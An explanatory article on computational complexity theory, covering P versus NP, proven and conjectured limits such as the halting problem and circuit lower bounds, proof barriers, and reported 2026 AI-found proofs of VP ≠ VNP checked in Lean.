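# Known and unknown limits of computation: which problems are believed intractable, and what that tells us about machine learning

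## What are known unknowns and unknown unknowns about computation?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. It grew out of the mathematical logic of the 1930s and became a field of its own in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers had fast algorithms for some problems but only very slow ones for others, and did not know whether the slow ones could be improved. They have since proved that a few problems have no fast algorithm, but they have no such proof for most of the problems that people care about. Decades of attempts to find fast algorithms for these problems have failed, and researchers widely believe that none exist.

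A machine learning system is a program running on a computer, so a proven limit on all programs applies to it too, however it was trained. A conjectured limit holds only if the conjecture is true. In October and November 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have refuted one famous conjecture about computation and proved another. There may also be kinds of algorithm or computer that nobody has yet imagined.

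### Rumsfeld's distinction

The usual names for these kinds of ignorance come from an answer that Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, gave on 12 February 2002. A reporter had asked him whether there was any evidence that Iraq would supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know; known unknowns, which we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002).

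In *Known and Unknown*, the memoir he finished in 2010, Rumsfeld defined the terms more fully. A known unknown is a gap in our knowledge that we know about and can potentially fill by asking the right questions. An unknown unknown is a gap we don't know exists. He had first heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s, on a commission on ballistic missiles. Some of its members worried that intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. Complexity theorists face a similar temptation to conclude that a problem has no fast algorithm because nobody has found one.

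Computation has examples of all three categories. One known known is that no algorithm can solve certain problems, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Whether P equals NP is a known unknown. Roughly, the question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have stated the question exactly, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the answer, still listed it as unsolved when Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* appeared in December 2026. A few days earlier, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, had reported rumors of unpublished breakthroughs, but they too described a solution to P versus NP as yet to happen.

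Quantum computing was once an unknown unknown. We can only give past examples of these, because anyone who can describe a possibility has already thought of it. In the early 1970s, when researchers first set out the theory of P and NP, nobody had proposed a computer that exploits the superposition of quantum states, so nobody could ask which hard problems such a machine would make easy. Peter Shor later showed that it could factor large integers quickly. Whether engineers can build one big enough remained a known unknown.

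In Rumsfeld's sense, a known unknown is a gap in knowledge that somebody might fill, such as whether a fast program can solve the problems in NP. Some writers also use the term for things that can never be found out, such as the answers that Turing's theorem puts beyond any algorithm. But that no program solves the halting problem is a proven fact, not a gap in knowledge. A forecaster who uses the same term for both will treat the belief that NP has no fast program as if it had been proven too.

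### Problems, algorithms and running time

In complexity theory a problem is a general question, and each particular input to it is an instance. An algorithm is a precisely specified list of instructions, and it solves the problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance. The problem called 3-SAT starts from a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions at once. The official description of the prize question, Cook's *The P versus NP Problem*, contains a small instance, which with its variables renamed reads:

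(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

A condition holds if at least one of its three parts holds. Making a and b true and c and d false satisfies all four conditions, so the answer is yes. Checking all 16 possible assignments by hand shows that nine work. Adding three short conditions (not a, not c and not d) changes the answer to no. With a and c false, b must be true to satisfy the first condition. Then d must be true to satisfy the third, but the added conditions require it to be false.

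The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes on the worst input of size n, as a function of n. For 3-SAT, we can let n be the number of variables. The simplest algorithm tries all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments. With 100 variables, that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> assignments, and a machine that tested 10<sup>18</sup> a second would need about 40,000 years. An algorithm that needed n<sup>3</sup> steps would take a million steps, which a laptop can perform in well under a second.

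| Variables (n) | Assignments (2<sup>n</sup>) | Time at 10<sup>18</sup> a second | n<sup>3</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | negligible | 64 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | a thousandth of a second | 125,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40,000 years | 1,000,000 |
| 110 | 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 41 million years | 1,331,000 |

With four variables, the exponential algorithm takes less work than the other one, but it becomes impractical as variables are added because each one doubles the work.

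Some algorithms solve 3-SAT faster than trying everything. In the early 2000s, when Cook wrote, the best one with a proven running time took about 1.5<sup>n</sup> steps. That cuts the time for 100 variables to under half a second on the same imaginary machine, but the growth is still exponential, and 171 variables would again take 40,000 years. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed a far larger improvement, to a time that grows more slowly than 2<sup>cn</sup> for every positive constant c. Three specialists who spoke to AFP for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* were then helping to organise an independent review. Even if the claim stands, the new running time is not polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* pointed out about OpenAI's algorithm.

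By convention, a problem is intractable if no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size n. Cook acknowledges exceptions to this convention. An algorithm that took n<sup>100</sup> steps would be hopeless even at n = 10, and some n<sup>3</sup> algorithms for certain questions about networks have constant factors so large that nobody could run them. He defends a more modest thesis, that a *natural* problem has a practical algorithm exactly when it has a polynomial-time one. This thesis depends heavily on the meaning of "natural", which he admits needs explaining.

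### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with easy tasks such as putting a list in alphabetical order. It can take a long time to discover that a problem is in P. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime belongs to NP, but no one proved that it is also in P until three computer scientists in Kanpur did so in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

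NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time, given the right piece of evidence, called a certificate. For the four-condition formula, the certificate is the assignment, which can be checked against each condition in turn. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", rather than "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. No one knows whether NP contains any problems that are not in P.

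The definition requires short proofs only for yes-answers, not for no-answers. The seven-condition formula happened to have a three-step refutation, but most researchers doubt that any proof system has short refutations for every unsatisfiable formula. This is also a conjecture.

These classes cover only yes-or-no questions, although people usually want the solution itself. For 3-SAT this matters little, because a fast algorithm for deciding whether a formula has a solution would also let us find one quickly. In the four-condition formula, we can set a to true and run the algorithm on what is left. The answer is yes, so we keep that value. We then do the same with b and c. When we set d to true, the answer is no, so d must be false, which completes the solution after four runs.

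A reduction translates one problem into another, so that an algorithm for the second also solves the first. For example, 3-SAT can be reduced to the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all directly linked. The four-condition formula becomes a network of twelve points, one for each part of each condition. Two points are linked if they come from different conditions and don't contradict each other, so a is never linked to "not a". If the network contains a clique of four, the formula can be satisfied, because the clique must include one point from each condition, and since no two conflict, all four parts can be true together. Conversely, any satisfying assignment makes at least one part of each condition true, and picking one true part from each condition gives a clique. Here, one such clique is a, b, a and "not c", taken from the four conditions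 in order. Building the network takes little time even for large formulas, so a fast algorithm for clique would give a fast one for 3-SAT. Therefore, if 3-SAT is intractable, so is clique.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT has this property. He showed how to express the workings of the checking program for any problem in NP as one long formula, whose variables stand for the unknown certificate and the states of the machine. The formula has a solution exactly when the program would accept some certificate. Leonid Levin reached a similar result independently, and Richard Karp added 20 more problems in 1972. The list now includes many hundreds, some of them scheduling and routing problems with industrial value. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would prove that P equals NP.

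### Why lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds

An upper bound is a running time that some algorithm achieves. One can be proved by giving an algorithm, showing that it is correct and counting its steps. For example, trying every assignment solves 3-SAT with n variables in at most 2<sup>n</sup> times the time needed to check one assignment. A lower bound is a running time that no algorithm can beat, and failed attempts to find a faster algorithm, however many, do not prove one.

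A famous routing puzzle shows the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. Eurasia Review recounts that on 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check its length. By June, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's route was at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible. They did not prove that it was the shortest until 20 May 2004. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

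Proving that a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden is the shortest means ruling out a finite number of other routes, all of them orderings of the same places. Proving a lower bound for 3-SAT is harder in one respect, because it means ruling out infinitely many possible algorithms that have no common form. Some might not search through assignments at all, and might rest on mathematics that nobody has developed. P versus NP is a known unknown because the question is precisely stated, but its answer depends on unknown unknowns, since people have conceived of only a tiny part of the possible algorithms.

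Turing made it possible to prove that no algorithm can solve a particular problem. He described a simple mathematical machine and argued that it could carry out every possible algorithm. As Quanta Magazine explains, any procedure for deciding mathematical truth would have to be one of these machines, so Turing could derive a contradiction from its existence without knowing how it worked. Researchers have seldom found such general arguments about running times. When Cook wrote, nobody could even rule out an algorithm for satisfiability whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

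A lower bound on running time also depends on the type of computer. Turing's theorem covers quantum computers, which cannot solve the halting problem either, but limits on speed may not carry over. Nobody knows a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for Turing machines, and a proof that none exists would not rule out Shor's algorithm, which factors in polynomial time on a quantum computer. A lower bound proven for one type of computer rules out every faster algorithm for that type, including those nobody has thought of, but another type might still be faster.

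### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Several of the recent claims about computation come with proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step, which is most useful when a proof is too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude model, and it fills 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers.

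It makes sense to certify a formal proof separately from the claim that its statement matches the accompanying paper. According to the Lean language reference, a successful check means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the stated definitions and axioms. A person has to judge whether that statement means what the paper claims. For example, if someone formalised "this algorithm solves 3-SAT quickly" with a definition of running time that counted a long subroutine as a single step, Lean could accept a valid proof even though the algorithm is slow.

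Such mistakes do happen. In an informal test that no one else has reviewed, igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, gave an automated prover 823 textbook problems. It produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements correctly expressed the problem. This is weak evidence about a single famous conjecture, whose formal statement many experts will read, but stronger evidence about results produced by the hundred.

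Proof-checking software can also go wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of code that earned Lean's check marks for a theorem that took more than 350 years to prove. The code exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. The kernel was sound, a list of the proof's axioms exposed the extra assumption, and Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. But the kernel has had bugs in the past. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it helps to have versions written in several programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

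The Lean reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends its strictest procedure when the stakes are high. Under that procedure, a trusted person writes the statement, and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reduced checking a proof to four questions: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Xataka found all four answers satisfactory for the Riemann proof.

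On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP. When Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported on Anthropic's proof four days later, it had passed three independently written checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Even a correct proof would not by itself show that P differs from NP.

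## Which limits have been proven, and why not more?

The strongest proven limits on all programs come from one trick, called diagonalisation. You construct a program that runs other programs and then does the opposite of what they do. Turing used this trick in 1936, and the claimed proofs about VP and VNP use it too.

### The halting problem

Suppose someone had written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H outputs "halts" if p eventually stops on x and "runs forever" if it doesn't, and H itself always stops. A programmer could then use H as a subroutine in a new program, D. Given the text of a program p, D calls H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

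D can be given its own text as input. If D then stops, H must have output "runs forever", which is wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output "halts", which is also wrong. So no such H can exist.

The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. Many particular cases are easy, such as a program that prints one line and exits. In principle, we can also easily check whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. A time limit makes the question solvable, but solving it may still take a long time, and a version of the theorem's proof shows how long.

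### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. In the usual modern form of their time hierarchy theorem, some problem can be solved in f(n) steps but not in g(n) steps whenever f(n) grows faster than g(n) × log g(n) and a machine can compute f(n) within f(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in n<sup>3</sup> steps but not in n<sup>2</sup>.

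The proof is easiest to follow for a bigger gap, between polynomial and exponential time. Consider a program D that takes the text of a program p, n symbols long, and does the following:

1. It runs p, with p's own text as the input, for at most 2<sup>n</sup> steps.
2. If p outputs "yes" within that time, D outputs "no".
3. In every other case, including when time runs out, D outputs "yes".

D always stops, and even with the overhead of running another program it needs only exponential time. No program whose running time is limited to a fixed power of n can give the same outputs as D on every input. Suppose a program q did so in n<sup>100</sup> steps. We can lengthen q with comment lines, which don't change what it does, until it is well over 1,000 symbols long. At that length 2<sup>n</sup> is larger than n<sup>100</sup>, so when D receives the lengthened q as input, D has time to run it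 to the end and output the opposite. So q gives a different output from D on that input, which contradicts what we supposed. The same argument works for any other fixed power of n.

The table shows where the name "diagonalisation" comes from. The outputs of A, B and C are made up. D reverses the outputs on the diagonal, so its row can't match any of the rows above it.

| Program | Given the text of A | Given the text of B | Given the text of C |
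|---|---|---|---|
| A | **yes** | no | no |
| B | no | **no** | yes |
| C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| D | **no** | **yes** | **no** |

It follows that P is smaller than EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in exponential time. NP lies between the two, because a program with exponential time can try every possible certificate. Since P and EXP differ, NP must differ from at least one of them. Most researchers believe it differs from both, but nobody has proven either difference.

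### Chess on large boards

The problem that D solves is artificial, but in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a similar limit for a generalised form of chess. It is played on an n × n board, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. They showed that every problem in EXP reduces to this one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. Generalised chess therefore needs exponential time, whether or not P equals NP.

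This result depends on the rules. Ordinary chess has a rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. James Storer showed in 1983 that if a rule of this kind limits games to a polynomial number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proven that PSPACE is larger than P, so under that rule it is only a conjecture that generalised chess is hard.

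Neither result applies to the ordinary 8 × 8 board. A lower bound of this type describes how running time grows with n, and on the ordinary board n is always 8. There are fewer than 10<sup>50</sup> legal positions, so a program could in principle store the correct verdict for each and look it up in a fixed time. No one could build such a table, but the theorem doesn't rule out a small, fast program that plays perfectly on 64 squares. It also doesn't limit how well an imperfect program can play, and chess programs have long been better than any human player.

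### Shallow circuits cannot compute parity

No one has proved a similar limit for 3-SAT by diagonalisation, so in the 1980s many researchers studied circuits instead. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT of its inputs, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem requires a separate circuit for each input length. Any program that runs in polynomial time can be converted into circuits of polynomial size. A proof that 3-SAT has no circuits of polynomial size would therefore show that P differs from NP.

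Researchers have proven strong limits on shallow circuits, in which the number of gates between input and output stays fixed as the input grows. Only enormous circuits of this kind can compute parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved this in the early 1980s, and Miklós Ajtai proved it independently.

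The simplest case is a circuit with one layer of AND gates, which may use the inputs or their negations, feeding a single OR gate. If any AND gate outputs 1, so does the circuit. Each useful AND gate must therefore depend on all n inputs, because if it left one out, flipping that input would change the parity but not the gate's output. A gate that depends on every input outputs 1 for exactly one string. There are 2<sup>n−1</sup> strings with an odd number of ones, so the circuit needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> AND gates. For 100 inputs, that is about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

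For circuits with more layers, the proof works by setting most of the inputs to 0 or 1 at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, and a similar OR gate will almost certainly receive a 1, which fixes their outputs. The rest of the bottom layers is simple enough to rewrite and merge, which removes a layer. After a few rounds of this, the circuit's output no longer depends on the remaining free inputs. But the parity changes whenever any free input flips, so the circuit can't have been computing parity.

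A deeper circuit can do this with few gates by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. For 100 bits, this takes 99 combinations in seven rounds. Each combination uses four gates, for a total of 396.

Much less is proven about circuits of unrestricted depth. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that most functions need huge circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For 100 inputs, most need more than 10<sup>28</sup> gates. But his argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many. The largest lower bound proven for an explicitly described problem in NP is about 3.1n two-input gates for n inputs, or 310 gates for 100 inputs, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022. Proving that P differs from NP through circuit size would require a lower bound larger than every polynomial in n.

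### Relativisation

Three theorems partly explain this lack of progress. Each shows that no proof technique in a particular family can prove that P differs from NP.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved the earliest of them in 1975, and it concerns diagonalisation. They considered programs equipped with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that returns the answer to any question of one fixed type in a single step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works if every program has the same oracle, because D only runs other programs and reverses their outputs, and it can make any oracle call that they make. Complexity theorists say that a proof like this relativises.

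Baker, Gill and Solovay then found an oracle that makes P equal to NP. It solves a problem to which every problem in PSPACE reduces, so a fast program with this oracle can solve anything in PSPACE. Giving the program certificates to check doesn't let it solve anything more, because a program with polynomial memory can try the certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory, and can work out the oracle's answers without calling it.

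They also found an oracle that makes P different from NP. It contains a secret list of strings, and the problem is to decide whether any string of n bits is on the list. Anyone given such a string can confirm it with one call to the oracle, so with this oracle the problem is in NP. A program that isn't given the string has to search for it. If n is 100 and the program makes n<sup>3</sup> calls, it can test only about one in 10<sup>24</sup> of the possible strings. Baker, Gill and Solovay could therefore take the polynomial-time programs one at a time and choose the list so that each gives a wrong answer for some n.

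A relativising proof that P differs from NP would also show that they differ when programs have the PSPACE oracle, but with that oracle they are equal. A relativising proof that they are equal is also impossible, because they differ when programs have the secret list as an oracle. A proof either way must therefore use some fact about computation that fails for some oracles. Such a proof may use diagonalisation but also needs other techniques.

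### Natural proofs

The parity proof avoids this barrier because it examines individual gates. Researchers hoped to extend such arguments to circuits of any depth, but in 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a reason to expect this to fail.

A function of n bits has a truth table with 2<sup>n</sup> entries, one for each possible input. Razborov and Rudich noticed that proofs of circuit lower bounds generally rely on a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. They called a proof natural if this property also meets two conditions:

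- A program can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the truth table.
- The property is common, in that a random function has it with probability at least 1/2<sup>cn</sup> for some constant c.

The parity proof is natural. It relies on the property that a function never becomes constant when all but a modest number of its inputs are fixed. A program can test for this property by trying every way of fixing inputs. Each input is 0, 1 or free, so there are at most 3<sup>n</sup> ways, roughly the size of the truth table to the power 1.6. A random function almost always has the property.

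Suppose someone found a natural proof that a problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits of any depth. The test in that proof could break ciphers. Someone with the secret key can compute a pseudorandom function with a small circuit, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. An attacker could apply the test to a function's truth table. A truly random function would pass reasonably often, but a pseudorandom function would never pass, because it has a small circuit. The attacker could therefore tell the two apart in time 2<sup>cn</sup> for some constant c.

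Cryptographers could try to prevent this by using a longer key. Suppose that breaking a function with a k-bit key takes at least 2<sup>k<sup>ε</sup></sup> steps, for some fixed ε above zero. They could choose k so that k<sup>ε</sup> equals n<sup>2</sup>, and the attack would then take at least 2<sup>n<sup>2</sup></sup> steps, far more than the test takes. So if pseudorandom functions this strong exist, the natural proof can't exist.

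Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP, and most also believe that strong pseudorandom functions exist. If such functions do exist, a broad class of arguments called natural proofs cannot show that P differs from NP. Razborov and Rudich showed, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can establish an exponential lower bound for the discrete logarithm, a problem from number theory on which several ciphers depend. If the problem were that hard, it would supply the pseudorandom functions that rule out such a proof.

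A proof can avoid the natural proofs barrier by using a property that is rare or very hard to test. Diagonalisation uses a rare property, because it builds a single function that differs from every fast program on some input. A successful proof might therefore combine diagonalisation, to avoid this barrier, with a close look at how circuits work, to avoid relativisation.

### Algebrisation

Around 1990 researchers found a way around relativisation by turning logical formulas into polynomials. They wrote 1 for true, 0 for false, 1 − a for "not a" and ab for "a and b". The condition "a or b or c" then becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), which is 0 when a, b and c are all 0, and 1 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The polynomial also has values at other numbers, such as 9 when a = 2, b = 3 and c = 5. These values have no logical meaning, but they carry information about the whole formula.

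Adi Shamir used this method to prove that for any problem in PSPACE, someone with little computing power can check an answer by questioning a powerful but untrusted machine. His theorem is false relative to some oracles, so the proof doesn't relativise.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method isn't enough either. They let programs call a polynomial version of the oracle, which agrees with the original on zeros and ones but also has values at other numbers. Shamir's theorem and similar results still hold after this change, but whether P equals NP still depends on the oracle. The two classes are equal with a suitable PSPACE oracle, because a program with polynomial memory can also evaluate the polynomial, but they differ with other oracles. A proof that P differs from NP must therefore use facts about computation that Shamir's method doesn't capture.

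In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a lower bound that gets past all three barriers. He showed that some problems in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, have no polynomial-size shallow circuits, even when the gates can also compute remainders, for example to test whether the number of ones is a multiple of six. His proof combined diagonalisation with a slightly faster algorithm for testing whether such circuits can ever output 1. But NEXP is a much larger class than NP, and the proof doesn't extend to circuits of unrestricted depth.

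### Determinants and permanents

In 1979, Leslie Valiant proposed a different approach. He suggested that two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent, might be easier to tell apart with algebra than with logic, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Both formulas take a square table of numbers, called a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) therefore give a determinant of 4 − 6 = −2 and a permanent of 4 + 6 = 10.

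The permanent of a larger matrix is a sum of products. Each product contains one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice of entries. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. A 13 × 13 matrix already has more than six billion products, as NDTV points out.

Gaussian elimination computes determinants quickly because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but it now requires only one product because the other contains a zero. For a 13 × 13 matrix, the method takes fewer than a thousand multiplications. The same subtraction changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so the method doesn't work for permanents. The best known methods for the permanent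 of an n × n matrix take about 2<sup>n</sup> operations.

Researchers already had good reason to think that the permanent is hard to compute. Suppose that the rows of a matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 marks each job that a worker can do. The permanent then counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that this is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, although checking whether at least one such assignment exists takes only polynomial time.

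### VP and VNP

An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, uses only addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. A family of polynomials, one for each n, is in the class VP if the number of variables, the degree and the number of operations such circuits need all grow at most polynomially in n. The limit on degree excludes x<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, which takes only n squarings but has degree 2<sup>n</sup>. The determinant is in VP. Gaussian elimination uses division, which these circuits lack, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that an algorithm by Berkowitz computes the determinant without division.

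VNP contains the polynomials we can get by taking a VP polynomial with some extra variables, setting those variables to 0 or 1 in every possible way, and adding up the results. These settings correspond to the certificates in NP, but we sum over all of them instead of asking whether at least one works.

For example, to compute the 2 × 2 permanent, ad + bc, we use four extra variables, one for each matrix entry, to mark which entries are chosen. We can easily construct a polynomial g that equals the product of the chosen entries if there is exactly one in each row and column, and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 ways to set the four variables, 14 give 0 and the other two give ad and bc, so the sum of g over all settings is the permanent. The same construction works for any n × n matrix, with 2<sup>n<sup>2</sup></sup> settings.

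Valiant conjectured that VP is smaller than VNP. He also proved that every family in VNP reduces to the permanent, so the conjecture is true exactly when the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits. The reduction fails in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

Another version of the question is how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of an n × n matrix. For n = 2, changing the sign of one off-diagonal entry is enough. For n = 3, no pattern of sign changes works, but a 7 × 7 matrix does. If VP differs from VNP, the size of the matrix must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

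### The proofs of November 2026

Before 2026 mathematicians were far from proving this. For algebraic circuits of unrestricted depth, the best lower bound for an explicit low-degree polynomial in n variables was of order n log n, which Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a paper claiming a bound larger than every polynomial, and OpenAI released another later the same day.

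Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compared the two bounds. According to Anthropic's paper, the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2 to the power c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup>, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, because n<sup>k</sup> is 2 to the power k log n, and both (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> and (log n)<sup>5/4</sup> eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log n.

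But "eventually" can mean only for very large matrices. The table gives the matrix size at which each bound would reach a given power of n, assuming c = 1 and base-2 logarithms. The true constants may differ, so the figures only illustrate the rate of growth.

| Bound reaches | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| n<sup>2</sup> | n = 256 | n = 65,536 |
| n<sup>4</sup> | n = 2<sup>64</sup> | n = 2<sup>256</sup> |
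| n<sup>10</sup> | n = 2<sup>1,000</sup> | n = 2<sup>10,000</sup> |

The best known circuits for the permanent use about 2<sup>n</sup> operations, so even if both proofs are correct, the minimum number needed could lie anywhere in a vast range. The bounds would settle Valiant's conjecture, but they would not give a useful estimate of how many operations a matrix of practical size requires.

Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and names Claude as its only author, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. The paper also claims a similar bound for a polynomial that describes round trips through a network. That bound holds in every number system, including those where 1 + 1 = 0, and both bounds cover circuits that only approximate the polynomials. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes a proof with two cases. One uses diagonalisation and the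 other uses a rank argument, which generally means turning a polynomial into a matrix and showing that the matrix's rank is too high for a small circuit to have produced the polynomial.

The two proofs are not entirely independent evidence. Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar, though he wrote that he understood little of the proofs so far. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that they share some ideas but differ at key steps.

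Both companies also published Lean versions, and Anthropic's runs to about 73,000 lines. Aaronson considers the result certified well beyond what a journal would normally require. But NDTV quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." On 3 December Eurasia Review still described the separation of VP from VNP as "claimed".

The main check left for people is whether the Lean statements match the papers. OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, none of which proved that P differs from NP. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's mathematical library, warned that some of the formal proofs appeared to establish weaker statements than the papers claimed, although he had not confirmed this himself. The check should be manageable for Valiant's conjecture, because reviewers need to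 read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, such as those of a circuit, its size and the permanent, rather than all 73,000 lines. Understanding why the proof works will take longer.

It is only partly clear how the proofs get past the barriers. Aaronson thinks that diagonalisation should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier because, as Razborov and Rudich's theorem suggests, the argument doesn't rely on a property that many functions have. He expects that something also explains how they avoid an algebraic version of relativisation, but he could not yet say what. The proofs make essentially no use of geometric complexity theory, a long-running programme by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni that aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced geometry.

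### Why P versus NP remains open

Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a limit on the circuits need not be a limit on the computers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an algebraic circuit has to produce the right formula for all numbers, whereas an ordinary program can work with strings of zeros and ones in any way. For example, x and x<sup>2</sup> are different polynomials, but they are equal when x is 0 or 1. A program that only receives zeros and ones can therefore take shortcuts that would be wrong as algebra, and Valiant's conjecture doesn't rule these out.

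In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an example of how different the two settings can be. It is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit with one layer of OR gates feeding an AND gate can ever output 1, since this is essentially the satisfiability problem. The algebraic counterpart is to decide whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial, and a fast randomised algorithm solves it. The algorithm picks random numbers for the variables and evaluates the circuit. If the polynomial has degree 100 and isn't zero, random whole numbers between 1 and 10,000 make it equal zero at most 1% of the time. Ten trials cut the chance of a mistake to at most one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

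Fortnow also points out that the closest Boolean equivalent of Valiant's conjecture is weaker than the result people usually try to prove on the way to P ≠ NP. It concerns counting the solutions to NP problems, and it rules out only polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most of order (log n)<sup>2</sup>. Proving even that would be a major advance, but it doesn't follow from VP ≠ VNP.

The known implication goes in the other direction. Peter Bürgisser showed that if VP equalled VNP, problems in NP would have polynomial-size circuits, although for the complex numbers his argument assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A proof that VP differs from VNP therefore rules out one way NP could have been easy. This is only weak evidence for P ≠ NP, since few researchers thought VP and VNP were equal. Aaronson raised his confidence that P differs from NP from 95% to 96%, having lowered it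 from 97% after the claims about 3-SAT in October.

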